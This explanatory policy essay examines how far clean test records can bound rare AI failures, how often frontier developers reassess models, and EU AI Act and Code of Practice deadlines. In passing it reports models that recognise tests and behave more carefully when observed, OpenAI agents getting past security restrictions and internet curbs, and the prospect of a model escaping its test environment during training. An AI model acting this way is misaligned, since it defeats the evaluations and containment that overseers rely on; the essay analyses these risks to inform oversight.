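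Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 queries to 100,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. They may be right, since a developer with a million test queries would need to extrapolate only three orders of magnitude to reach a billion. But the riskiest queries at that scale may not follow the same line. Butler and Finelli's extrapolation for repaired software also looked like a straight line, and nobody could check it in the range that mattered.

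An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), addresses the narrower problem of estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token, a word or part of a word, will be one particular token. One approach is importance sampling, in which researchers search for inputs that produce the token, test many of them, and correct for having chosen them deliberately. This fails if they can't find such inputs, so Wu and Hilton also proposed activation extrapolation. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers can then calculate how much of that distribution would lead to the token, even if no input they tried produced it.

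Their version splits each set of activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This works only if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, points out that the method makes the parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, so the estimates can be biased. Butler and Finelli found much the same problem with separately written programs, since multiplying small probabilities gives a very small number whether or not the independence is real.

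### Which assumptions fail for AI

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but AI tests often resemble each other. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests but perhaps only 100 independent ones. The upper bound could then be nearer 3% than 0.03%. Failures in use are not independent either. When someone publishes a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, thousands of people can cause the same failure within a day.

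Past tests also apply only to uses like the ones tested. Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's explanation that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes an unchanged system in an unchanged environment. Waymo had to pause its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that more miles on city streets would not have revealed. Users of a general-purpose model keep finding new uses for it. If 1% of a model's uses are of a kind that nobody tested, and it fails in one in 100 of them, it will fail 100 times a day at a million uses a day, however many tests it has passed on the other 99%.

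The model also changes. Strictly, every update restarts the count of clean tests, because the earlier tests were of a different model. A developer can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the argument would rest on engineering judgement rather than clean tests. Repairs restart the count too, so if a model fails test 9,000 and the developer fixes the fault, the 8,999 clean tests before it no longer count. If a developer updates a model every month and people use it a million times a day, each version gets about 30 million uses. Even if all of them are clean, the lowest upper bound anyone can put on that version's failure rate is one in ten million uses.

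Attackers undermine this calculation the most, because the rule of three describes failures that turn up by chance, while an attacker looks for them. A failure that occurs in one in a billion ordinary queries may take a skilled attacker an afternoon to find. Repeating the same query is enough if its elicitation probability isn't zero. For example, a query that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. Jones and colleagues account for such repetition in their forecasts, but they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

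The last assumption is that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption by selling diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Frontier models can sometimes tell that a prompt comes from a test, and some have written this in their reasoning. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a run of tests without failures is weaker evidence that failures are rare, even if nobody intended the difference in behaviour.

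The size of the effect depends on how many tests the model recognises. If it recognises 90% of 10,000 tests and never fails those, only the other 1,000 are evidence about real use, and the bound rises from three failures in 10,000 to three in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The developer usually doesn't know the percentage. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real use helps, but running more of the same kind does not. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or small trial releases. But they propose this to match the kinds of queries people send, and a model could still notice signs of a test.

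### What a failure-rate objective can demand

A regulator can set a performance objective as a failure rate if developers can run enough tests to check it. An objective of at most one failure in 100,000 uses needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible if a computer can reliably recognise a failure. But the rule has to define what counts as a failure, which queries to use, which model version it covers and what confidence level it requires. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many clean tests.

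The rule must also specify what happens after a failed attempt. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a rule-of-three test. If its developer can try 20 times with fresh queries, the chance that it passes at least once is 64%. Regulators can prevent this by counting every attempt, but then even a model with a third of the allowed failure rate would fail a single attempt 63% of the time. To pass reliably, a model must be much safer than the rule requires, or the developer must run a larger test that allows for a few failures.

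A clean record is never enough by itself to rule out catastrophic failures. If a model has had n uses without a catastrophe, then by the rule of three its catastrophe rate could still be as high as 3/n, which would mean an average of three catastrophes in the next n uses, however large n is. A month without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out one in the next equally busy month, and expanding the model's use in stages doesn't change this.

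A regulator can still write "less than one catastrophe in a billion uses" into a rule, as aviation does with flight hours, but it can't expect testing to prove that a model meets that limit. It would have to accept other evidence, such as limits on what the model can access, or low rates of the earlier failures proposed as objectives in the first section. The developer would then need to explain in its safety case why those failures come before the catastrophe and why the tests would reveal them.

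## How often AI developers reassess their models

Clean test results are evidence about one version of a model, so developers have to repeat their assessments as they build new versions. Some developers' published safety frameworks set a reassessment interval in months. Others rely on triggers, such as a set increase in the computing power used to develop a model or the appearance of a dangerous capability.

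Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each once promised new assessments after a stated increase in computing power, but all three have since dropped the specific figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and studies developers' policies, published an early comparison of three developers, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that evaluations typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment. These stages don't specify how often a model is reassessed, and the stage after deployment can last for years.

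### Anthropic's move from computing power to the calendar

Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. The company promised a full assessment every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so if a developer triples its computing power and makes training three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

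The first version also called for a sixfold buffer, so that a test would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. The effective compute of a model that only just passed could grow at most fourfold before the next test, so the buffer covered the whole gap between assessments, with some room for error.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it did not fully follow these rules. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than well. It also replaced the buffer with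 informal estimates of how much further progress would improve a model, because it could not make confident predictions.

A three-day delay is a poor reason to double the interval between tests. The concern about rushed tests is a better one, because a weak test every three months could easily miss a capability that a thorough test every six months would find. The loss of the buffer probably mattered more than the longer interval. Without a buffer, a clean result shows only that a model was below the threshold on the day of the test, not how long it will stay there.

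Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and the riskiest ones in internal use, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) gave the same schedule.

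| Version | Calendar interval | Compute trigger | Margin for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3 months | Fourfold | Sixfold buffer |
| October 2024 | 6 months' worth of improvements made after training | Fourfold | Informal estimates, and a case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold |
| July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None | No set figure |

Two events can require Anthropic to produce an analysis between reports. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is a determination by the company that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, after which it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" in both cases. It had less discretion when the trigger was a fourfold increase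 in effective compute.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it tests its models more often than that. In the report, it considers all the relevant models together and judges whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a system card with each model release, describing the model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic also loosened its commitments on how it will respond to a bad assessment. It had earlier committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, for example if it has a model past its threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic's response to a reassessment now depends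 on what its rivals are doing as well as on the hazard of its own model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic describes even its published safety goals as "no hard commitments".

Other parts of the framework became stricter. The trust that oversees Anthropic alongside its board can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company must disclose each redaction. Anthropic can still pause when the framework does not require it to, as it did this autumn.

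### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI initially set a shorter compute interval between tests than Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, required dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. OpenAI was to train a copy of the model to be good at the dangerous task, then test it with and without safeguards.

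*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* considered OpenAI's interval safer than Anthropic's fourfold one, if OpenAI could keep to it. It pointed out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so something else might change the risk over a threefold increase or less. The example does not quite show this, since a fivefold increase is larger than Anthropic's interval and would have included at least one assessment. It does show that an important ability can go from absent to complete within one or two of Anthropic's intervals.

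The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no compute interval for reassessment. OpenAI assesses frontier models before releasing them, and also assesses other systems and updates that substantially increase capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthened the requirements for reducing them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

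In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach, and published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. The latter covers released models and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, some models that OpenAI uses only internally. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company would revise its rules again.

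Astra, an OpenAI model that was then unreleased, shows a capability trigger working. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI had obtained the test results over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. A company that waited for a scheduled six-monthly report might have taken months to tell anyone. But the trigger worked only because OpenAI was already running the tests. Any capability trigger depends on the time between the tests that could set it off, and that interval is usually not public.

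In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2025 versions, it promised only to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. It still allowed for progress between evaluations by setting an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response plan, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). An alert threshold is a sensible way to allow for growth, but nobody can work out how low to set it without knowing when the next evaluation will be, and "regularly" does not specify that.

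### How much a model can improve in one interval

Whether six months is a long time depends on how fast models improve. One measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then over an interval of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates fall between the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), for example, gives roughly four months. The choice changes the answer considerably:

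| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |

If time horizons double every four months, the contents of the previous Risk Report could be up to seven months old when a new one is published on the last permitted day. The time horizon would have grown 3.4-fold over those seven months. The table also shows that a fixed interval goes out of date when growth speeds up. A three-month interval allows 1.7-fold growth if horizons double every four months. If they double every 89 days, a regulator would have to shorten the interval to about 67 days to keep the same limit on growth.

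METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours that spring. A time horizon of eight hours would grow to about 23 hours in six months if it doubled every four months. Any estimate of growth beyond 16 hours is an extrapolation, like the straight lines in the previous section. METR also revised its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

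A longer time horizon does not in itself mean greater risk, because it does not measure a model's tendency to cause harm, what the model has access to or how well the safeguards work. A model's horizon could grow eightfold without making a catastrophe more likely if the developer had improved its controls in the meantime. Growth of only a fifth could also be enough for a model to complete every step of a cyberattack unaided. The calculation gives a rough idea of how out of date an assessment is, but it does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

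The same arithmetic shows what Anthropic gave up when it dropped the compute trigger. To explain what it means by doubled progress, the company uses the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, and 81-fold in a year at twice the rate. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, but they are useful for comparing the two kinds of rule:

| | At 9-fold a year | At 81-fold a year |
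|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute over six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Time until a fourfold compute trigger applies | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |

At the slower rate, a six-month interval is stricter than the compute trigger and keeps growth between assessments well within the old sixfold buffer. At the faster rate, the six-month interval allows more growth than the buffer covered, while the compute trigger prompts assessments twice as often without a change to the rule. However, the compute trigger relies on estimates of training efficiency, which are uncertain and which outsiders can't check. Using both rules, as Anthropic did until February, protects against either one failing.

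### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews provided by Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

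Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI automating AI research. The company treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled from its normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below double, but its confidence interval extends well to either side. More frequent measurements of this kind would not have settled whether the threshold was met, because the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than its distance from the threshold.

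The judgement was disputed even for earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' larger report, writing that the threshold looked already crossed. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

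On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing concerned where the company's research is heading.

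Looking ahead like this restores some of the margin that Anthropic lost with the sixfold buffer, since the company can act before a dangerous model exists. It also makes the decision harder to check. If METR was right that the crossing happened in July, almost four months passed before the announcement. Anthropic had published a full assessment on time in August, but it was difficult to decide what the evidence meant.

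Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. The new text clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research while overall progress stays constant or slows. The company reasoned, fairly, that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. But outsiders can compare two assessments only if the threshold is the same in both, and Anthropic changed this one twice between February and July.

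Crossing the framework's threshold has mostly procedural consequences. Anthropic must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such models, and must pursue security and monitoring goals, but it need not stop training. Development can also move faster than the reporting schedule. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. All three could fall within one six-month reporting interval, so the 30-day trigger for internal models matters more than the reports do.

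### Waiting after each model

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on later ones has a fixed length but is triggered by the end of training. At this summer's pace of a new internal model every month or two, 14 days would be a modest part of the time between models.

The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law would have a much larger effect. At the same pace, one model would often still be waiting when the next finished training, so developers could not use each new model to speed up work on its immediate successor. This seems to be the purpose of what he calls a speed limit. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he also wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment when the risks are unacceptable. Without that power, a waiting period guarantees time for tests but does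 not ensure that anyone acts on the results.

### Two OpenAI pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, after its agents got past security restrictions (see "How long the AI agent breaches of 2026 went unnoticed"). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

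The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

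The August pause was set to last two weeks, while the September pause ends when a condition is met. A two-week limit is easy to understand, but it bears no obvious relation to how long repairs take. If engineers need five weeks to fix a containment system, the pause ends too early, and if they need four days, it lasts ten days longer than necessary. A condition avoids both errors, provided that someone can tell when the company has met it. OpenAI's reported condition is its own confidence, with no stated test or outside judge. A company under commercial pressure may become confident before its evidence justifies it.

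It remains unclear whether the September pause has ended. Outsiders depend on OpenAI to announce its end and explain which safeguards allowed it. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is more clearly defined, with a minimum length and a condition for extending it. No incident prompted that delay, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### Safety cases before training continues

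OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would make it routine to decide whether a large training run should continue, by requiring a written safety argument first. Safety cases usually support a decision to put something into use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of deployment. An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

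It makes sense to require a safety case earlier for AI than for a bridge, because a model can take harmful actions while it is still in training. A model that practises on real computer tasks may escape its test environment long before any customer sees it. The safety case for a training run would have to show what the model could do if it tried, what stops it from reaching outside systems, and how quickly staff would notice a problem and halt the run.

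The objective is specific to the case and sets no waiting period. A developer might finish its safety argument in a few days for a weak model in a well-sealed environment, but need months for a model like Astra. Because the model changes during the training run, an argument that was sound at the start may fail halfway through. A safety case for training therefore needs its own reassessment interval or trigger, such as each doubling of effective compute. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed could serve as triggers if developers could reliably tell when a model reaches them.

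Anthropic's August Risk Report shows what such an argument can look like. Its section on misaligned models builds on eight numbered claims. For instance, Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including sudden changes in capability with scale and models recognising tests more often than it believes.

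The strength of this argument depends on what probabilities its terms stand for. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2%, and "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe means 60%. The remaining risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% instead, the remaining risk is 0.04%. A reader could therefore accept every claim and still be unsure of the risk by a factor of 20. Separating the argument into claims still helps, because a critic can challenge them one at a time, which isn't possible with an overall verdict of "low risk".

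If a developer publishes its safety case, outsiders without access to the company can check whether it came before training continued, whether its argument follows logically, and whether the developer later breached its own conditions, but not the evidence for each claim. METR had much better access than the public, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

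Openness has a real drawback for any safety case that describes how a frontier model learns. The usual solution is for a trusted reviewer to see everything and publish only a conclusion, but such reviews take time. METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, and by the time METR published its review of the August Risk Report on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. Under OpenAI's proposal, an outside reviewer could influence a training run only by reading the safety case before the run continued, so the developer would have to wait for the reviewer as well as its own engineers.

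## Assessment and monitoring periods in EU AI law

A company can change its own reassessment interval, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets some assessment and monitoring periods in law. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or works as a safety component in a lift, and general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

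The EU AI Act sets the periods for high-risk systems. It also requires providers of frontier models (the companies that put them on the market) to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify the intervals. Those are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

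| Kind of period | High-risk systems (AI Act) | Frontier models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | None | None for risk estimates |
| Test | No minimum | 20 business days, suggested for most evaluations |
| Monitoring | The system's lifetime | Until the model leaves the market |
| Reassessment | Mainly after a substantial modification | 6 months for model reports, 12 months for frameworks, plus triggers |
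| Retention | At least 6 months for logs, 10 years for documents | At least 5 years for incident records, 10 years for other documents |

The missing modelling period matters for tail risks. Companies that sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and the Code suggests a percentage range with an amount of damage as one format. But the Code does not specify what period the percentage covers, so two companies could report the same 1% for very different risks. A company may also give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, which leaves the period even less clear.

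### High-risk systems

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The FDA instead varies the length of follow-up for gene therapies.

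Unlike a five-year period, a lifetime monitoring period can't end just before a late harm appears. But a provider could monitor a system for 15 years and learn very little, for example by only counting complaints. The monitoring plan, which every provider must write, therefore has to specify how to collect useful data.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override this. Logs often contain personal data, which is an argument for deleting them early.

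Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications and rejects a woman in January. In September she learns that the system has been marking down applicants like her. If the company kept its logs for only six months, the record of how the system scored her is gone. A suitable period for hiring should probably last at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim. But the company itself decides what period is suitable, and it can cite the six months stated in the law.

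Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Importers must keep copies of certificates and instructions for the same period. An investigator in year 8 could therefore read how the provider designed and tested the system, but might not find records of how it affected people.

The EU AI Act requires providers to reassess high-risk systems mainly after a substantial modification, not every year. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under the 2024 text, certificates from outside bodies also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, but many high-risk systems don't need one.

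### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Few of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and most duties of providers and deployers, including those on logs and documents. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

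The amending law did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. It is unclear what the two articles can require in practice for now, because neither the definition of a high-risk system nor the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check apply yet.

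If a system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool sold in 2026 and never significantly changed might therefore escape lifetime monitoring. The draft US rule on low-level radioactive waste made a similar concession to existing sites.

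The Commission also has more time to explain what a monitoring plan should contain. The 2024 Act required it to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. Under the amended Article 72, it must instead issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, as the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* shows. Guidance gives providers more flexibility than a binding template, but those in areas such as hiring may see the template only three months before their other duties begin. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on monitoring and incident reports, according to its list on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments share documents.

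### When a frontier model needs a new assessment

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, including designing the tests, running them and analysing the results. The 20-day figure is only an example, and harder or newer methods may need longer.

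The company records its reasoning in a Model Report, which it must give to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report.

In the report, the company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, it must reassess the model and update the report. It must do the same if something else seriously undermines the argument, such as access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss, or a better evaluation method. An incident with a similar model from another company can be enough. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

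There is also a fixed interval. For its most capable models on the market, a company must reassess the risks and send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Three exceptions apply:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
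- the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed

The exception for unchanged models is reasonable if the hazard comes mostly from the model itself. But attackers can learn to exploit a model that hasn't changed. Without a scheduled assessment, the company must notice that this has happened and decide that it undermines the safety argument.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter checks, such as automated tests. Each company chooses when to run them and justifies its choice in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing the timing on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the number of users or the tools a model can access, but it sets no numbers. A company could run the checks at every doubling of training compute, or much less often. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval, so it can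 object to a weak choice, but outsiders may see only a summary.

Companies must also review the framework itself at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if they have reason to think it is becoming inadequate or that they are not following it. The review covers how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months.

Monitoring lasts from release until the company withdraws the model from the market. The duty then ends even if copies of published weights are still running. The duty to protect unpublished weights from theft lasts longer, until the company publishes or securely deletes them.

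### Forecasting the next risk tier

Companies that sign the Code must divide their main risks into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do. A tier for biological risk might be the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

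The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties and make its best efforts to use what it learns from monitoring. The Code does not link the forecast to the reassessment interval, though it could.

Suppose one company forecasts a 20% chance of passing the next tier within six months, and another forecasts a 2% chance. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance reaches 5% after about six weeks for the first company and about 15 months for the second. A regulator that wanted at most a 5% chance of a crossing between assessments would give these companies very different intervals, but the Code gives both six months.

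The drawback is that the company writes the forecast, so it would have a reason to underestimate the risk if a lower estimate allowed a longer interval. A regulator could limit this incentive by keeping six months as the maximum and letting forecasts only shorten the interval.

Companies must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, whereas Anthropic formerly used a sixfold buffer. A single number for every company and risk would be hard to justify, but without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a margin is generous or token.

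### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act and the Code set similar deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. These deadlines are maximums, and the Act requires providers to report as soon as they establish that their system probably played a part in the incident.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Frontier models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
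| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for what the Act calls a widespread infringement. Under the Code, a company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

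The Article 73 deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident, while the Code's run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Under the Code, a company that hears of a power cut on Monday and first suspects its model three weeks later has two days from that later date. This is fair to a company that had no reason to suspect its model, but it doesn't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed (see "How long the AI agent breaches of 2026 went unnoticed").

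### One model over 24 months

Suppose that a company that has signed the Code releases its most capable model on 4 December 2026 and keeps improving it. On 10 September 2027 it learns that someone used the model in a serious cyberattack. It fixes the weakness and resolves the incident on 1 November. Its main duties would be:

| Latest date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2026 | Approve the safety framework, two weeks before release |
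| 4 December 2026 | Finish the full risk assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 4 June 2027 | Reassess the model and update the report after six months |
| 15 September 2027 | Send the first incident report, five days after learning of the model's involvement |
| 13 October 2027 | Send a follow-up report, four weeks later |
| 1 November 2027 | Update the Model Report because of the attack (the Code sets no exact date) |
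| 4 December 2027 | Review the framework after 12 months |
| 31 December 2027 | Send the final incident report, 60 days after resolving the incident |
| 1 May 2028 | Reassess the model and update the report, six months after the last update |
| 1 November 2028 | Update the report again, unless a more capable model is less than a month away |
| 4 December 2028 | Review the framework again |

If the company were going to release a better model on 20 November 2028, it could skip the update due on 1 November. The Code doesn't specify what happens if that release is then delayed.

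Lighter checks would continue throughout, at the points the company had chosen. The company would have to keep its technical documentation until at least December 2036 and its records of the attack until at least late 2032. It would also have to monitor the old model until withdrawing it, even after the better one came out.

If the model never changed and nothing went wrong, the exception for unchanged models would remove every six-month update, leaving only the monitoring, the lighter checks and the two framework reviews. The same rule can therefore require anywhere from zero to four scheduled full reassessments over two years.

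### Are the intervals too slow or too rigid?

The six-month interval applies only to models already on the market, because each new model needs its own assessment before release. Major changes to a model on the market trigger an earlier update. This resolves much of the concern that six months is slow when a developer finishes a new model every month or two.

The objection is stronger for models that companies use internally. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Code still expects companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but before release it mostly expects the lighter checks. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it has a 30-day trigger for internal models.

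A shorter interval would also leave less time for work other than testing. If a full round of evaluations takes 20 business days, or four weeks, it would fill about 31% of a three-month interval and 15% of a six-month one. Anthropic gave up its three-month interval partly because its teams were rushing. Companies can reuse earlier work, so the real share may be lower, but on these figures triggers seem a better remedy than a shorter interval.

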